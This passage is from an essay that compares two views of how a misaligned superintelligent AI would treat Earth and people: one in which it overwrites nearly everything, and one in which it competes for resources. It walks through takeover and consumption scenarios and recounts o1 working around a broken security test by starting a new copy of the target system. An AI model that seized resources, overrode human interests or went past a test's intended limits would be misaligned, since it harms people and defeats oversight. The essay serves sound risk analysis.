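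The AI could avoid the conflict by moving its industry into space, where it can keep adding surfaces to radiate heat. It would have to start early, because if energy use doubles every year, waste heat grows from 1% of absorbed sunlight to 100% in less than seven years. At that pace, Christiano's estimate of a one-month delay seems optimistic for saving the whole planet, though a month might be enough to get people into shelters. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the galaxies it could reach.

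### What each view predicts

The overwriting claim and the competition reply make similar predictions for some very capable AIs and quite different ones for others:

| Kind of AI | Competition reply | Overwriting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded goal | Takes everything that is worth more than the effort of collecting it | Changes nearly everything |
| Bounded goal | Does limited damage near its own activities | Changes a great deal, even though it needs little |
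| Slight concern for people | Spares people if the price is low enough, but perhaps not other species | Alters people even if it keeps them |
| Rival AIs | Do more damage while the race lasts | Change nearly everything, with or without a race |

With an *unbounded goal*, the predictions are almost the same. They differ only about things that aren't worth collecting, and fewer things fall into that group as an AI becomes more capable. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which is 400 billion years of human energy use at today's rate, or about a week of the Sun's entire output. An AI with a Dyson sphere might well find the rock and iron worth that much energy, and the chapel bell would then be destroyed with the rest of the planet, whether or not the AI had a use for its bronze.

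If an AI stripped Earth of its resources, we therefore still couldn't tell which view was right. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely result of rushing to build superintelligence is that it consumes Earth for resources. Like Bensinger's, their forecast is bleak but based on competition for resources.

The views differ most about an AI with a *bounded goal*. Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI has less reason to try to control everything if its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future. If the competition reply is right, such an AI on the plateau would use the water and land it needed and leave most of the valley alone.

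Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt that a satisfiable or lazy AI would leave the rest alone. An AI that can be satisfied may still need a whole solar system or galaxy. A lazy AI might build a hard-working one. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a servant that will do all their work from then on. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that only wants a good enough result, since building a maximizer is one way to get it.

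They also expect companies to avoid building easily satisfied AIs. *Can we just make it lazy?* argues that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He sees early signs of tenacity in OpenAI's o1 model from 2024. During a security test, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another way into the test system, started a new copy of the computer and had it print the secret o1 was looking for.

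These are good reasons to expect few very capable AIs to have small needs, but not to expect that one with small needs would do much damage. A goal that takes a galaxy to satisfy leads to damage through consumption, as the competition reply predicts. The servant is a more serious problem, but an AI gains from building one only if the job is hard or tedious enough to justify the trouble and the risk. An AI that needs ten megawatts of computing can get it far more easily than it can design a superintelligence. Like the factory aiming for exactly 15 widgets, it might still want ever more control as insurance. But if its goal also penalizes effort, it will stop at some point, and nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's case suggests that it would go on to rearrange the rest of the valley.

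If an AI has *slight concern for people*, then under the competition reply, what happens to them depends on how many resources it would take to leave them alone. Soares's worry about imitations is closer to the overwriting claim. An AI that values happy humans, for example, may find that the people alive today are a poor way to get them. It could change their memories, languages and attachments, because its concern doesn't cover those things. Some of the same changes would be expected under the competition reply, since a simpler or smaller human might take less energy to support. The two views differ on traits that take no extra resources to keep, such as a taste for one kind of music over another, which the AI would leave alone under the competition reply.

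The form of an AI's concern for humans may matter more than its strength. Another of Soares's readers suggested that an AI shaped by human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It would leave existing humans alone, though it would have no wish to create them if there were none. Such an AI would preserve people's traits without having to value each one separately. Nobody has shown that training would produce this respect, or that the respect would survive as the AI became more capable.

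With *rival AIs*, both views imply severe damage, but the competition reply also implies that the damage should ease once one AI wins or the rivals make peace. A month's delay would then matter little again, and an AI that cares slightly about people could accept that delay to protect whoever is left. Species that died out during the race would stay extinct unless the AI had a reason to recreate them.

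### Whether skill makes an AI more precise

Greater skill makes it easier both to spare things and to take them. A skilled AI could keep its solar collectors from blocking Earth's sunlight, build shelters quickly and send its waste heat into space. The same engineering would let it take the planet apart in a week, and its goal determines which it does.

Like the sailors with rats aboard, an AI may have selfish reasons to prevent a by-product. Wasted heat is wasted energy, so any AI gains by making its machines more efficient. Suppose the AI on the plateau needs a fixed amount of computing, which takes ten gigawatts at first. If it makes the machines a thousand times as efficient, it needs only ten megawatts and can leave nearly all of the river to the trout. An AI that wants as much computing as possible would instead do a thousand times as much with the same ten gigawatts, and the river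 would stay just as warm.
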